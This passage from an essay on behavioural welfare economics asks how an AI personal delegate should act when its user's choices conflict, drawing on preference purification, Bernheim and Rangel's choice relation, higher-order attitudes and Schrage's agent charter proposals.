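Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, accepts for the sake of argument that prospect theory describes people correctly and that they ought to follow expected utility theory, but still rejects the method. The basic utilities are supposed to measure how much someone values each outcome. An analyst who puts them straight into an expected-utility calculation requires her to be neutral towards risk in pursuing what she values. Expected utility theory doesn't require this. As long as a cautious person's choices are consistent, her utility function can bend more sharply than her valuation of the outcomes. Purification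 removes this caution along with the loss aversion. Thoma concludes that the analyst is no longer just helping people pursue their own ends, and that where rationality permits several attitudes to risk, the analyst should defer to theirs as far as possible. She also doubts that the estimated utilities isolate how much people value outcomes.

This objection matters more for a pension than for a warranty. Within expected utility theory, it takes extreme caution to justify paying 20 euros to avoid an average loss of 10. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption in economics, would buy this warranty only if she had less than about 244 euros to her name. With a pension, moderate caution can change the right choice, and a delegate that removed it could expose the user to losses that she had good reason to avoid. (Economists also disagree about whether loss aversion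 is a mistake at all.)

### Is there anyone inside to recover?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea of recovering hidden preferences. They argue that this "purification" assumes every person contains an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of ordinary psychology that distorts its decisions. Nobody has found such an agent. Behavioural economists began by showing that real thinking often fails to produce consistent preferences, so they need a reason to believe that consistent ones exist underneath.

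In a 1990 experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. Loss aversion explains the gap, since the sellers were thinking about losing something, but we can't tell from this which group was wrong. Setting the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 1 would lower the sellers' price towards $3.12 without showing that they had overvalued their mugs.

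Even perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee that a person would settle on one value, though a defender of purification will say it does. Infante and colleagues describe a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes along with perfect information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. Suppose that these facts don't settle whether the cake or the fruit is better for him. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he follows it, so the position of the cake can still affect his choice.

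The user's health plan may be a case of this kind. Although she can multiply 30 by 12, she may find the wider cover worth having when she thinks about a monthly budget but not when she thinks about a year's holidays. If careful thought doesn't settle the question, D*(X) has no single value, and the delegate has no error to remove.

Reflection can also produce an answer that the person didn't already have. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, found that he had made the inconsistent pair of choices that Allais predicted. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, worked out which tickets mattered, asked himself what he preferred in that simpler case and reversed one of his choices. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct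 way to resolve the conflict. A different line of thought might have led him to reverse the other choice.

They also question what mistake people are making. The experimenters tell people the probabilities, and someone who has just heard that a chance is 1% would presumably say 1% if asked, even though prospect theory represents people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. Likewise, a user who reads that 5% of these appliances break down and buys the warranty anyway doesn't hold a false belief about the risk.

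Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Competing energy suppliers often sell exactly the same product on different tariffs, and a customer who pays more has made a mistake, because the ranking of prices doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. The painkiller example is similar, provided the user wants only relief.

### When someone has to choose anyway

Some defenders of purification think it doesn't need the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and argues that purification needs only the structural kind. On this view, a delegate could look for consistent preferences close to its user's own without claiming that she already holds them. This seems to answer the charge of bad psychology well,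 but it helps less in choosing the health plan, because the delegate could make her preferences consistent by ranking either plan first.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification is one of the main targets of Infante and colleagues, holds that satisfying someone's preferences is usually good evidence of what benefits her, but is not what her well-being consists in. (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to him, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.) In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) observes that anyone who calls a choice flawed needs some standard of correctness. If that standard is the user's welfare, a delegate can decline the warranty because it is bad for her, without supposing that she secretly prefers to go without it. But the delegate can then no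 longer claim to be following her own judgement, which was the attraction of aiming at her considered choice.

Bleichrodt and colleagues defend their method more modestly. They concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and offer the method as the best they can think of when someone has to decide quickly on poor data. Infante and colleagues do not object to this. They would let a doctor adjust a patient's answers to fit a workable model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

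*If nudge cannot be applied* (Li, Li and Wakker, 2013) shows how hard it can be to avoid such tidying. In its example, a patient with poor eyesight is temporarily unconscious, and a treatment available only now has a 90% chance of giving him perfect vision and a 10% chance of leaving him blind. A survey of 10,000 similar people, using one standard method, indicates that the treatment is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 91%, so the doctor should not treat him. A second method puts the threshold at 85%, so the doctor should. At least one of these thresholds must be wrong, but the doctor cannot avoid a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. Averaging the two gives 88%, which favours treatment. Treating him also risks a smaller error, since the 90% chance of success is only one percentage point below the first threshold but five above the second.

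The case becomes harder if the client once answered the first survey himself and also gave 91%. Li and colleagues expect some readers to respect his answer and others to treat him, suspecting that he is as inconsistent as the other 10,000. A delegate faces the same choice whenever it uses an average λ from published studies to overrule something its user has said.

The example depends on the client being unable to speak and the treatment being urgent. A personal delegate will sometimes be in a similar position, for instance when a fare is about to expire while its user is asleep. But it can usually show her both descriptions of the health plan and ask what she wants.

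## The case for acting only where the user's choices agree

A delegate that checked every purchase with its user would save her little trouble, so it needs a rule for when it may act alone. The cautious rule lets it rank one option above another only where the user's own choices never contradict that ranking. Where her choices conflict, the delegate asks her or leaves the decision alone, rather than trying to work out what she really wants.

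Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed the theory behind this rule for economists who advise governments. Their planner, like a delegate, must choose for someone whose choices are inconsistent. In their view, choices can guide the planner "because they are choices", whatever goes on in the person's head. The method therefore does not rely on the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise in preference purification.

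### Options and the conditions of choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice situation by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but should not affect how a planner judges the result. Examples include when the person chooses, how the options are presented, which option is the default, and a number the person happened to see beforehand. For the health plan, X is the set of plans on offer, and d is whether the insurer quotes monthly or yearly prices.

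Almost any feature of a situation could instead count as part of the option. The user would then have chosen "wider cover at a monthly price" in January and "basic cover at a yearly price" in June, and her choices would never have conflicted. But each option would exist in only one situation, so her choice there would offer no guidance anywhere else. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when somebody else chooses. A planner who has to give a person a red car or a green one can ask which she would take, because the colour doesn't depend on who picks the car. But a delegate can't provide "spending, chosen by her on payday", only spending that the delegate chose, so to get any guidance from her choices it has to treat their timing as an ancillary condition.

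This convention leaves out that people can care about who chooses. The man in Bernheim's earlier example, who might be happiest if someone else imposed the selfish division, cares about this. So does a user who enjoys picking presents for her friends. If a delegate buys exactly the present she would have picked, she still loses the enjoyment of picking it, but a comparison of the presents would show no difference.

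### The unambiguous choice relation

Option x ranks above option y if the user never chooses y when x is available. More formally, let C(X, d) be the options she is willing to choose in situation (X, d). Then

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

Bernheim and Rangel call P* the unambiguous choice relation and show that it has no cycles under two assumptions. Every finite set of options must appear under at least one ancillary condition, and the user must be willing to choose something in every situation. Suppose P* ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If someone offered her all three, she would reject B because A is available, C because B is available, and A because C is available. She would choose nothing, which the assumptions rule out. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

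No real record covers every possible menu, so a delegate has to predict the missing choices, and those can change the ranking. A user who sees options only in pairs might choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, which is a cycle. If she chooses a when all three are on offer, c no longer ranks above a and the cycle disappears. The relation then ranks a above b and b above c but leaves a and c unranked, so it isn't always transitive. A delegate only needs the relation to have no cycles, because then every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats, and the delegate can't be led through a series of approved exchanges, paying a fee for each, back to the option it started with.

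P* also "never overrules choice". If the user would choose an option from a menu under at least one ancillary condition that counts, P* ranks nothing else on that menu above it. A relation that ranked nothing would also have this property, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks the most pairs of any relation that has it. If another relation placed x above y where P* did not, the user would choose y from some menu containing both, and the other relation would overrule that choice.

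An option can be unbeaten even if the user would not choose it from the menu in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Buying nothing is unbeaten because she chooses it when there are thirty flavours. Strawberry is also unbeaten because she chooses it over each alternative when there are only two. A delegate could therefore buy the strawberry jam without going against her choices as a whole.

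### Three health plans

Suppose the insurer adds a third plan. Plan A has wider cover, plan B has basic cover, and plan C has a large excess that the user dislikes. She ranks the plans A, B, C when she sees monthly prices and B, A, C when she sees yearly prices. In either case, she takes the highest-ranked plan available.

She never chooses C when A or B is on offer, whether the insurer quotes monthly or yearly prices, so A and B both rank above C. She chooses A over B at monthly prices but B over A at yearly prices, so neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel show that, in general, if a person chooses consistently under each ancillary condition, and every menu can appear under every condition, then P* amounts to unanimity, meaning that x ranks above y when it is higher in the person's ranking under every condition.

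The delegate can therefore discard C without asking her, then show her both prices and ask about A and B. If it can't reach her before enrolment closes, it can choose either plan without overruling her, but the company that built it will have decided how it chooses between them. Doing nothing may not help, because last year's policy might renew automatically.

The same method gives a range when the value of something to the user varies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) describes a person who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how someone frames the decision. Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, and doesn't try to narrow the range. Suppose the user would pay up to 22.50 euros for the appliance warranty in the shop but only 12 euros at home. Her delegate doesn't need to decide whether her loss aversion is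 a mistake. It can buy the warranty at 10 euros and decline it at 25, but at the actual price of 20 it has to ask her.

### Plans and paydays

The savings request is harder. A month before payday, the user would choose to save the money, but on payday she would choose to spend it. Because the moment of choice is an ancillary condition, her choices don't rank saving against spending. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because she makes it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices alone can't settle which to trust. But a delegate that abstains on payday is not neutral, because the money then stays where she can spend it.

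How often her choices conflict depends on the strength of her bias. For the β–δ formula, Bernheim and Rangel derive exactly which plans rank above which. Counting from the first moment at which she can choose, they compare U, the present-biased value that the formula gives to a plan, with a second sum:

W = u(0) + βδu(1) + β²δ²u(2) + β³δ³u(3) + …

W applies β again for each further period of waiting, so it never exceeds U. One plan ranks above another exactly when its W exceeds the other's U. The result assumes that she correctly predicts her later choices and that consuming nothing is worth zero.

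In the payday example, β is 0.7, δ is close to 1, and she can first choose a month ahead. Spending gives her 10 units of enjoyment after one month, so its U and W are both 7. Saving gives her 12 units a period later, so its U is 8.4 and its W is 0.49 × 12 = 5.88. Neither option ranks above the other, because saving's W of 5.88 is less than spending's 7, and spending's 7 is less than saving's U of 8.4. If saving gave her 15 units instead, its W would be 7.35 and it would rank above spending. She would then save even on payday, when the later reward is worth 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 to her and spending is worth 10. The two options are unranked only when the reward for saving is between 10 and about 14.3, where she plans to save but spends on payday.

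Over longer periods, the range becomes much wider, because allowing for every possible sequence of decisions means applying β repeatedly. Suppose that each period is a day, β is 0.95, and a reward is thirty days away. On the day before it arrives, she would give it up for something immediate that is 95% as good. A day earlier, knowing this, she would accept 95% of 95%, and so on. With the right series of temptations, she would give up the reward on the first day for about a fifth of its value. Waiting therefore ranks above taking 10 units today only if the reward is worth more than about 47. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods and a β of this size, the relation may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

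They can rank more plans by counting only decisions in which she commits to a whole plan at once, not those she makes in stages. For someone dividing a budget over time, the best plan is then the one with the highest U at the first moment. After that moment, U discounts only by δ, so this comes close to the common practice of treating β as an error. The result depends on nobody being able to choose her own past, so that only a choice at the first moment can trade enjoyment then against enjoyment later. It doesn't resolve the payday example, because if saving and spending are identical until payday, she can commit to either one on payday as well as a month before, and her choices on those two dates still conflict.

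### Striking out mistaken choices

The other way to rank more options is to remove some choices from the record. If the user never chooses y over x in the whole record, she never does so in part of it either, so removing choices can only add rankings, as long as the remaining choices still satisfy the two assumptions. A delegate could remove choices until it had whatever ranking its builder wanted, so it needs a strict test for which ones to remove.

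Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if the person misperceived what she was choosing from. She might have overlooked some options, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learned more slowly from experience than the information allowed. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. In a subtler case, a person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide.

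Bernheim restated the approach in 2016, this time basing deference on the idea that people are the best judges of their own well-being, provided they understand their options. He also doubts that "true preferences" exist. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, and that the weights may depend on the context. If so, some conflicts between choices involve no error, and the delegate has no true preference to find behind them.

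By his definition, a person makes a mistake when she misunderstands her options or their outcomes, given the information available to her, and would choose another available option if she understood. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she remembers it containing bananas. It actually contains pears, and a red box contains apples. She has misunderstood her options, but if she likes pears more than apples, the yellow box was still the right choice. Her choice was a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both.

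Suppose the delegate asks the user how much the wider cover would add to her costs over a year, and she says 30 euros. She has mistaken the monthly price for a yearly one, so the delegate discards the choices she made with monthly prices. Only her yearly ranking of B, A, C remains, so B now ranks above A and the delegate can choose the basic plan. If she had correctly said 360 euros, the monthly choices would stay and the plans would remain unranked. The effect of presentation on her choices doesn't by itself show that she misunderstood anything, though it may seem strange.

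Bernheim points out that the analyst doesn't have to know what the person believed instead. The analyst can exclude Norma's choice knowing only that she had forgotten the pears and would otherwise have picked the red box. Likewise, the delegate doesn't have to estimate the size of the user's error, as it would if it were calculating her considered choice.

Discarding choices based on a mistaken belief can also leave the delegate with too little evidence. If the user has always believed that the generic painkiller is weaker than the brand, the delegate has to discard every purchase of the brand, and she may never have chosen between the two while knowing that they are equivalent. The delegate then has evidence that she is mistaken, but not of what she would buy if she knew the facts. It can tell her what the generic contains, or try to predict her answer from choices that she made with better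 information.

Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. Bernheim imagines Norma opening the yellow box and wishing she had picked the red one. She might only be judging the options differently afterwards. If she says she had forgotten about the pears, however, she connects her choice to a misunderstanding. By this standard, a user's message that she wishes she had saved last month is no reason to ignore her payday spending, but a message that she thought the rent had already left her account would be.

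### Models of how the user chooses

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the unambiguous choice relation usually ranks few options, and fewer as the record grows. If the user once took plan C over plan A while in a hurry, A would no longer rank above C. A delegate that relied on this relation would therefore become less able to act alone the longer it worked for someone.

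Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with ignoring rare exceptions. How rare a choice is depends on how the analyst counts ancillary conditions, and the rare condition may be the one in which the person understands her options best. They show that small inconsistencies are less of a problem, because the relation approaches ordinary revealed preference as a person's choices approach those of a consistent chooser. But their proof requires all of her choices to be close to the consistent chooser's, so it doesn't cover someone who is usually consistent and occasionally far off.

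Rubinstein and Salant assume instead that a person has a stable preference and that some mental process distorts it. One such process is satisficing, described by Herbert Simon, in which a person takes the first option that is good enough. Suppose the insurer lists the health plans in the order A, B, C. The user takes the first plan that meets her standard, or the best one if none does, and her standard changes with the way the insurer quotes the prices. At yearly prices, she passes over A and takes B, so A fell short of her standard and she must prefer B to A. At monthly prices, she takes A, which shows only that A was good enough on that occasion. If the model is right, she prefers B, the basic plan, and the delegate can choose it without asking.

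This is much more useful than a tie, but it depends on the model. If the insurer had listed the basic plan first, the same choices would imply that she prefers the wider cover. Rubinstein and Salant emphasise that such models are testable, because some patterns of choice would contradict them. But the user's record is consistent both with satisficing and with thinking about money differently by the month than by the year.

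Rubinstein and Salant's method can even reverse a ranking on which all of a person's choices agree. They imagine someone who ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. She places b above a both times, so b ranks above a under the cautious rule. They suppose that if she reverses two options that are far apart in her real ranking, she also reverses everything in between. Her answers put c and d at opposite ends, so at least one answer must contain such a reversal. The only real rankings that fit both answers are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and a is above b in each. So choices can agree and still be wrong if the same process distorts all of them.

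Bernheim distrusts claims about preferences that no choice ever reveals. If no setting would ever get Norman to order salad, Bernheim won't accept an economist's claim that Norman really prefers it, is a victim of habit and would be better off with it. Where a distortion is real, he expects some other way of presenting the options to avoid it. Replying to Rubinstein and Salant's earlier model, in which people choose from lists, he suggests very short lists, or two options on a screen in positions that favour neither. He says their criticism of his approach in this case leaves out the step of excluding mistaken choices. If eye-tracking showed that people overlook items low on a list, he would count the resulting choices as misunderstandings too.

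He also argues that a correct model of behaviour may not show what is good for someone. Suppose a person considers only options that score above a threshold on one measure, then picks the one that scores highest on another. The first measure might be how good an option is and the second how eye-catching it is, or the reverse. Both accounts predict the same choices but disagree about which options are better for her. Bernheim thinks present bias has the same problem. Economists who treat it as an error assume the patient plan expresses what people want, but many cultures value living in the moment. He wonders whether the assumption is "simply a case of successful workaholics" prescribing their own habits.

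Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare what they call "model-less" and model-based approaches and favour models, while acknowledging that these have problems of their own. Rubinstein and Salant describe other work in which Manzini and Mariotti study people who first narrow the options to a shortlist and then choose from it according to their preferences. Such a model could help a delegate considerably. If the user filters health plans by price and never sees the ones on the next page, her failure to choose them is no evidence of whether she would like them. Bernheim could reach the same conclusion by excluding her choice, since she mistook the first page for the full list. He accepts such models where the evidence for them is good, so the dispute is largely about what to do when it is poor. If a delegate can ask the user, leaving two plans unranked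 only means sending her a short message, whereas relying on a wrong model could leave her with unsuitable cover for a year.

### Who decides what to strike

Striking out choices based on misunderstandings brings back some of the judgement that the cautious rule was supposed to avoid. A misread price is easy to verify, but Bernheim and Rangel also count wrong forecasts as misunderstandings. Suppose the user spends on payday because she expects to make up for it next month, though she never has. A builder who thinks people should save more could call this a misunderstanding and strike out every payday choice. Only her plans would remain, so saving would rank above spending, and the delegate would be correcting her present bias after all.

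Bernheim and Rangel have excluded choices on similar grounds, though with more evidence. In their work on addiction, they disregard choices people make around drug-related cues, because neuroscientific research indicates that addictive substances make the brain's reward-prediction system malfunction around those cues. Bernheim warns that this doesn't justify disregarding every choice that reverses a plan. His definition of a mistake also protects the user somewhat, because the builder would have to show that she saves when she forecasts correctly. The delegate could test this by showing her the past year's record on payday morning. If she still wants to spend the money, her choice still counts.

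Where the evidence is doubtful, Bernheim and Rangel would label a choice as provisionally suspect and check whether the ranking changes without it. A delegate could use this test to decide when to interrupt its user. If option A ranks above option C both with and without the suspect choice, the delegate can discard C. If the ranking depends on that choice, it should ask the user.

Bernheim and Rangel don't think the user can resolve the conflict by deciding in advance which of her choices should count. She would have to decide before payday, at the same distance from temptation as when she made the plan, so her answer can't show whether distance improves her judgement. Her answer would be another choice made under an ancillary condition, and giving it priority would need a justification that her choices don't provide. But a delegate, unlike a theory of welfare, has a reason to follow her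 answer, because it works for her and she has told it what to do.

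## The case for letting the user decide which biases are corrected

Suppose the user and a friend are equally loss-averse, so both would buy the 20-euro warranty, though it is equally poor value for both. The user likes being careful. Her friend puts her own caution down to nerves and wishes she would stop spending money because of it. On the fourth view, the user's delegate should buy the warranty and the friend's should decline it. The right choice on this view depends on which of her own tendencies each woman wants her delegate to follow, not on what she would choose herself or what a theorist would consider unbiased.

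Philosophers call a person's attitude to her own attitudes a higher-order attitude. Much of the discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep practicing every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

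### The patient who wishes she were bolder

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) applies this idea to people who choose for others. He imagines a doctor who can't tell which of two invented diseases a patient has. Examplitis is mostly harmless, but caseopathy is severely disabling. The available treatment cures only caseopathy and has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Treating the patient guarantees a middling result, while withholding treatment could lead to the best outcome or the worst. The right choice depends partly on how much risk to take, and the doctor and the patient may disagree about that.

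It is widely agreed that doctors should defer to a patient's view of how good or bad each outcome would be. Makins bases this deference on the two arguments Thoma examines, one from autonomy and one from the person's interests. He argues that both also support deferring to a patient's attitude to risk, because that attitude affects what she would choose and she has preferences about the risks she runs.

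Two problems then lead him to refine the rule. The first is that Buchak regards an attitude to risk as a way of organising means to ends, not as a desire, and nobody expects a doctor to imitate a patient's habit of listing pros and cons or trusting their gut. The second is that some patients dislike their own attitude to risk. One always takes the safe option but dislikes this about herself, because she misses benefits that she could get only by taking a risk. Another habitually gambles, with his health as with other things, and thinks himself foolhardy. A doctor who copied either of them would make a bad choice by the patient's own standards.

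Makins concludes that the doctor should follow the attitude to risk that the patient endorses on reflection. This also answers Buchak's point, since people can have desires about their attitudes to risk even if those attitudes aren't desires themselves. (Makins told Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, that patients' attitudes to risk do seem related to what they desire.) Makins thinks the refined rule fits both of the original reasons for deference. It fits autonomy, which many philosophers take to be the capacity to reflect on one's desires and act on those one endorses. It also fits the appeal to self-knowledge, because a smoker trying to quit draws on more of her self-knowledge when she judges her craving than when she merely feels it.

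Makins leaves open whether a doctor should defer to preferences that are actually irrational. A delegate's designer has to settle the question, because many economists would call present bias and loss aversion irrational. The fourth view therefore goes further than Makins and lets the user keep such a tendency if she stands by it.

### Finding out what someone endorses

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies to Makins. Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Reconsidering risk attitudes*, object that higher-order attitudes are hard to find and verify. A patient may never have told anyone that he wishes he were more cautious, and may not want to discuss it. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023) raises a similar doubt, and *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) warns that weighing such attitudes in mental healthcare can raise ethical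 problems.

As with the smart pantry, a longer record of choices won't solve this. Étienne Brown concludes that a recommender system almost has to ask its users what they want to see.

A personal delegate can ask its user which biases to correct, and some evidence suggests that the answers are usable. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers from a person's responses to other articles. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommendation, based on the person's predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance.

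Where the two models picked different articles, 52% of people chose to read the one that matched their actual preferences, against 40% for the one that matched their ideals. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. On seven-point scales, people enjoyed the "actual" article more (4.02 against 3.52) but felt better off for having read the "ideal" one (3.91 against 3.20). So researchers can elicit people's ideals and predict them to some extent. It is less clear whether the readers really were better off. The ideal model tended to pick personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and someone who has just read finance tips may feel she ought to say they did her good.

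Some users won't have decided which of their biases they want corrected. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that a language model guide people through a reflective dialogue to help them put their values into words. This approach assumes that people often form preferences by reflecting, which seems right, but it means that the model's questions may influence the attitudes they are meant to reveal.

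### How far up, and on whose authority

Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby also see no natural stopping point in a patient's preferences about her own preferences. The cautious patient wishes she were bolder, but she may have picked up that wish from an adventurous husband and want to be rid of it, and she may have mixed feelings about that too. It is therefore unclear why a doctor should stop at the second level, her wish to be bolder.

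The best reply comes from Frankfurt, who held that a person makes a desire her own by deciding to identify with it. That decision ends the series of higher-order desires, so a delegate doesn't need to know everything the user thinks about her own thoughts, only what she has decided it should do. But this reply gives an instruction authority because she gave it, so one she gave in a hurry has the same standing as one she considered for a week.

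Their remaining objection is that Makins's rule may be more paternalistic than simple deference. Few people spend much time reflecting on their attitude to risk, so if only the attitudes they have reflected on count as autonomous, most of their ordinary choices lose protection. The objection has some force against Makins, who concludes that doctors should follow the attitude the patient *would* endorse. A doctor who has to guess that attitude can easily substitute their own view, and a delegate that guessed would again be estimating its user's considered choice. The delegate can avoid guessing by counting only what the user has told it and otherwise following the user's usual choices.

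Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, separates patients who endorse their own attitude from patients who wish they had a different one. She accepts deference to the first group's higher-order attitudes but is less sure about the second's. This doubt is serious because the refined rule makes a difference only for the second group. Someone may also want to be a different sort of person without wanting to be treated like one. She may wish she liked opera, for example, and still be annoyed if a friend bought her a ticket. A delegate should therefore ask the user what she wants it to do, not what sort of person she wants to be. An instruction to take more risk with her pension than she would take herself is hard to misunderstand.

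Other critics think Makins defers too much. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) argues that an objective measure of health might conflict with what a patient prefers. Makins's *Defending deference* (2023) divides the criticisms into those about whether he defers too much or too little and those about how anyone could put his rule into practice. The possible conflict with objective health matters more for doctors, whose profession has its own goal, than for a delegate buying appliances with its user's money.

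### Settings, instructions, reports and delays

The simplest way to build this view into a delegate is to give each domain a setting with three options: "copy me", "correct me" and "ask me". The user could choose "correct me" for savings and painkillers, "copy me" for insurance and "ask me" for the health plan. One setting for all of her finances would be too coarse, because she may want to be cautious with appliances and bold with her pension. "Correct me" also requires a standard to correct toward. She has set one for savings, and the painkiller label provides another, but nobody knows what the correct health plan is.

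A standing instruction is more precise, and it can bind her later choices. For savings, she could write "move 100 euros on payday, even if I tell you not to that morning". In a study that Étienne Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time, which suggests some demand for such restraints. For the warranty, she could keep her caution by telling the delegate to insure anything that would cost more than 150 euros to replace, or remove it by telling the delegate to refuse any cover priced above the expected loss. "Compare health plans by yearly price" would lead to the basic plan, and "buy the cheapest pill with the same active ingredient" would get her the generic.

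Many people are bad at writing such instructions. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, about half the participants conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did so through written instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. But the comparison measured how closely a delegate matched what people chose, so someone who wrote "be bolder than I am" would have scored badly even if the delegate had obeyed her perfectly. A sensible approach is to learn the user's ordinary tastes from her choices and use instructions where she wants something different.

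The delegate could also tell the user whenever it departs from her predicted choice. This suits the painkillers, because a note saying "I bought the generic, which has the same ingredient and dose" corrects her belief and lets her object. It also works for the warranty if she can still buy one afterwards. For the health plan, the delegate has two predictions, one for each way of quoting the price, so whichever plan it picks departs from one of them, and it would have to report both predictions. With savings, the timing matters, because a payday report with an "undo" button tempts her to spend the money.

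A delay before acting helps with savings only if the user decides at the start of it. If she can't touch her pay for a month, she chooses as she would have a month before payday and tells the delegate to save. If the delegate asks again when the month is over, her preference reverses as usual and the delay has achieved nothing. Waiting a few days to decide on the warranty gets her away from the salesman, if the offer lasts that long. For the health plan, the delegate could show her the monthly price today and the yearly price next week, if enrolment stays open. Delay doesn't help with the painkillers, because tomorrow she will believe the same thing and still have the headache.

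### Schrage's charter and escrow

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an August 2026 working paper, Michael Schrage of MIT considers what a delegate should do when the user contradicts a standing instruction. He borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a person as several selves, present and future, with conflicting preferences. Schrage's example is a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight because she wants to go to bed. Economists usually worry about disloyal agents, but Schrage worries that a perfectly loyal one will side with whichever self typed the last instruction.

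His remedy starts with an "Agent Charter", a set of standing instructions about what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. In his sample charter, the agent must not assume that the officer's latest instruction outranks commitments she made deliberately. If the two conflict, it shows her the earlier commitment and the consequences of going ahead. It then asks which assumption, criterion of success, constraint or trade-off has changed, but she remains free to reverse her decisions.

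"Reflective Escrow" enforces a similar test. The agent completes a task but holds back the result until the person submits a revised request that changes one of those four things, not just the wording. Schrage intends this only for important conflicts, and the results of most actions would be released immediately.

Suppose a user tells her delegate to save some money, then asks for it on payday. If she says that her boiler has broken, that is a new constraint, and the delegate should release the money. If she says that this weekend matters more to her than she had thought, the reason could be a changed trade-off or present bias. The delegate must either accept almost any excuse or judge her reasons, and if it judges them, it is again deciding which of her choices are mistakes.

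Schrage's example of a supplier contract has a similar gap. The officer has told her agent to flag any renewal above 5%, but at 11pm she orders it to push one through. Schrage has the agent log the conflict and raise it with her instead of complying or refusing. This leaves open whether the contract renews while she decides. On payday, too, the money has to sit in one of two accounts while the user thinks, and she can spend it from only one of them.

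Schrage thinks a charter gets its authority from the way the person wrote it (explicitly, after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and willing to have the results evaluated), and doesn't claim that one of the selves is the real one. Distance is a doubtful source of authority because, as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, someone far from a pleasure may underrate it, so favouring distance already favours the planner. For a delegate, the better basis for the charter's authority is probably that the user chose this arrangement knowing it would sometimes frustrate her.

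Schrage concedes much of the objection that people will hate having their various selves measured and that constant deliberation would spoil the unselfconscious parts of life. He reserves his methods for consequential decisions, which would include choosing a pension or a health plan but probably not buying painkillers. Nobody seems to have tested these methods yet, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where he is a fellow, calls his approach theoretical.

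### When the settings are biased too

The biases that led the user to buy the warranty can also affect how she chooses her settings. Her answers may depend on the delegate's wording, so that she says yes to protection from repair bills but no to insurance that costs twice what it pays back on average. She may put off setting up the savings plan every month for the same reason she puts off saving. She may tell the delegate always to buy the branded painkiller because she thinks it is stronger. She may also be a poor judge of which delegate suits her, as many of Ellis and Huang's participants were. If she never opens the menu, she gets the company's defaults, which Schrage compares to a constitution somebody else wrote for her.

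Asking her to approve her settings at a higher level would only raise the same problem there, but a delegate just needs settings whose errors are small and easy to notice. It could ask about each important setting twice, in different words and on different days, and keep asking about individual purchases if her answers conflict. It could also show her how a setting would have changed last year's purchases. "I would have declined five warranties and saved you 90 euros, but you would have paid 60 for a repair" is much easier to judge than a question about loss aversion.

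Binding instructions need more safeguards, because the user may have misjudged how much she can afford to save. She could start with 50 euros a month for three months, after which the instruction lapses unless she renews it. She should also be able to cancel with a month's notice. If she is tempted to spend the money on payday, cancelling would then free only the next month's money, which she still prefers to save because it is a month away. If she cancels anyway, she has probably changed her mind about the plan. She also needs a way to get the money at once in an emergency, such as a broken boiler, though she will sometimes use it for other things, such as a weekend away.

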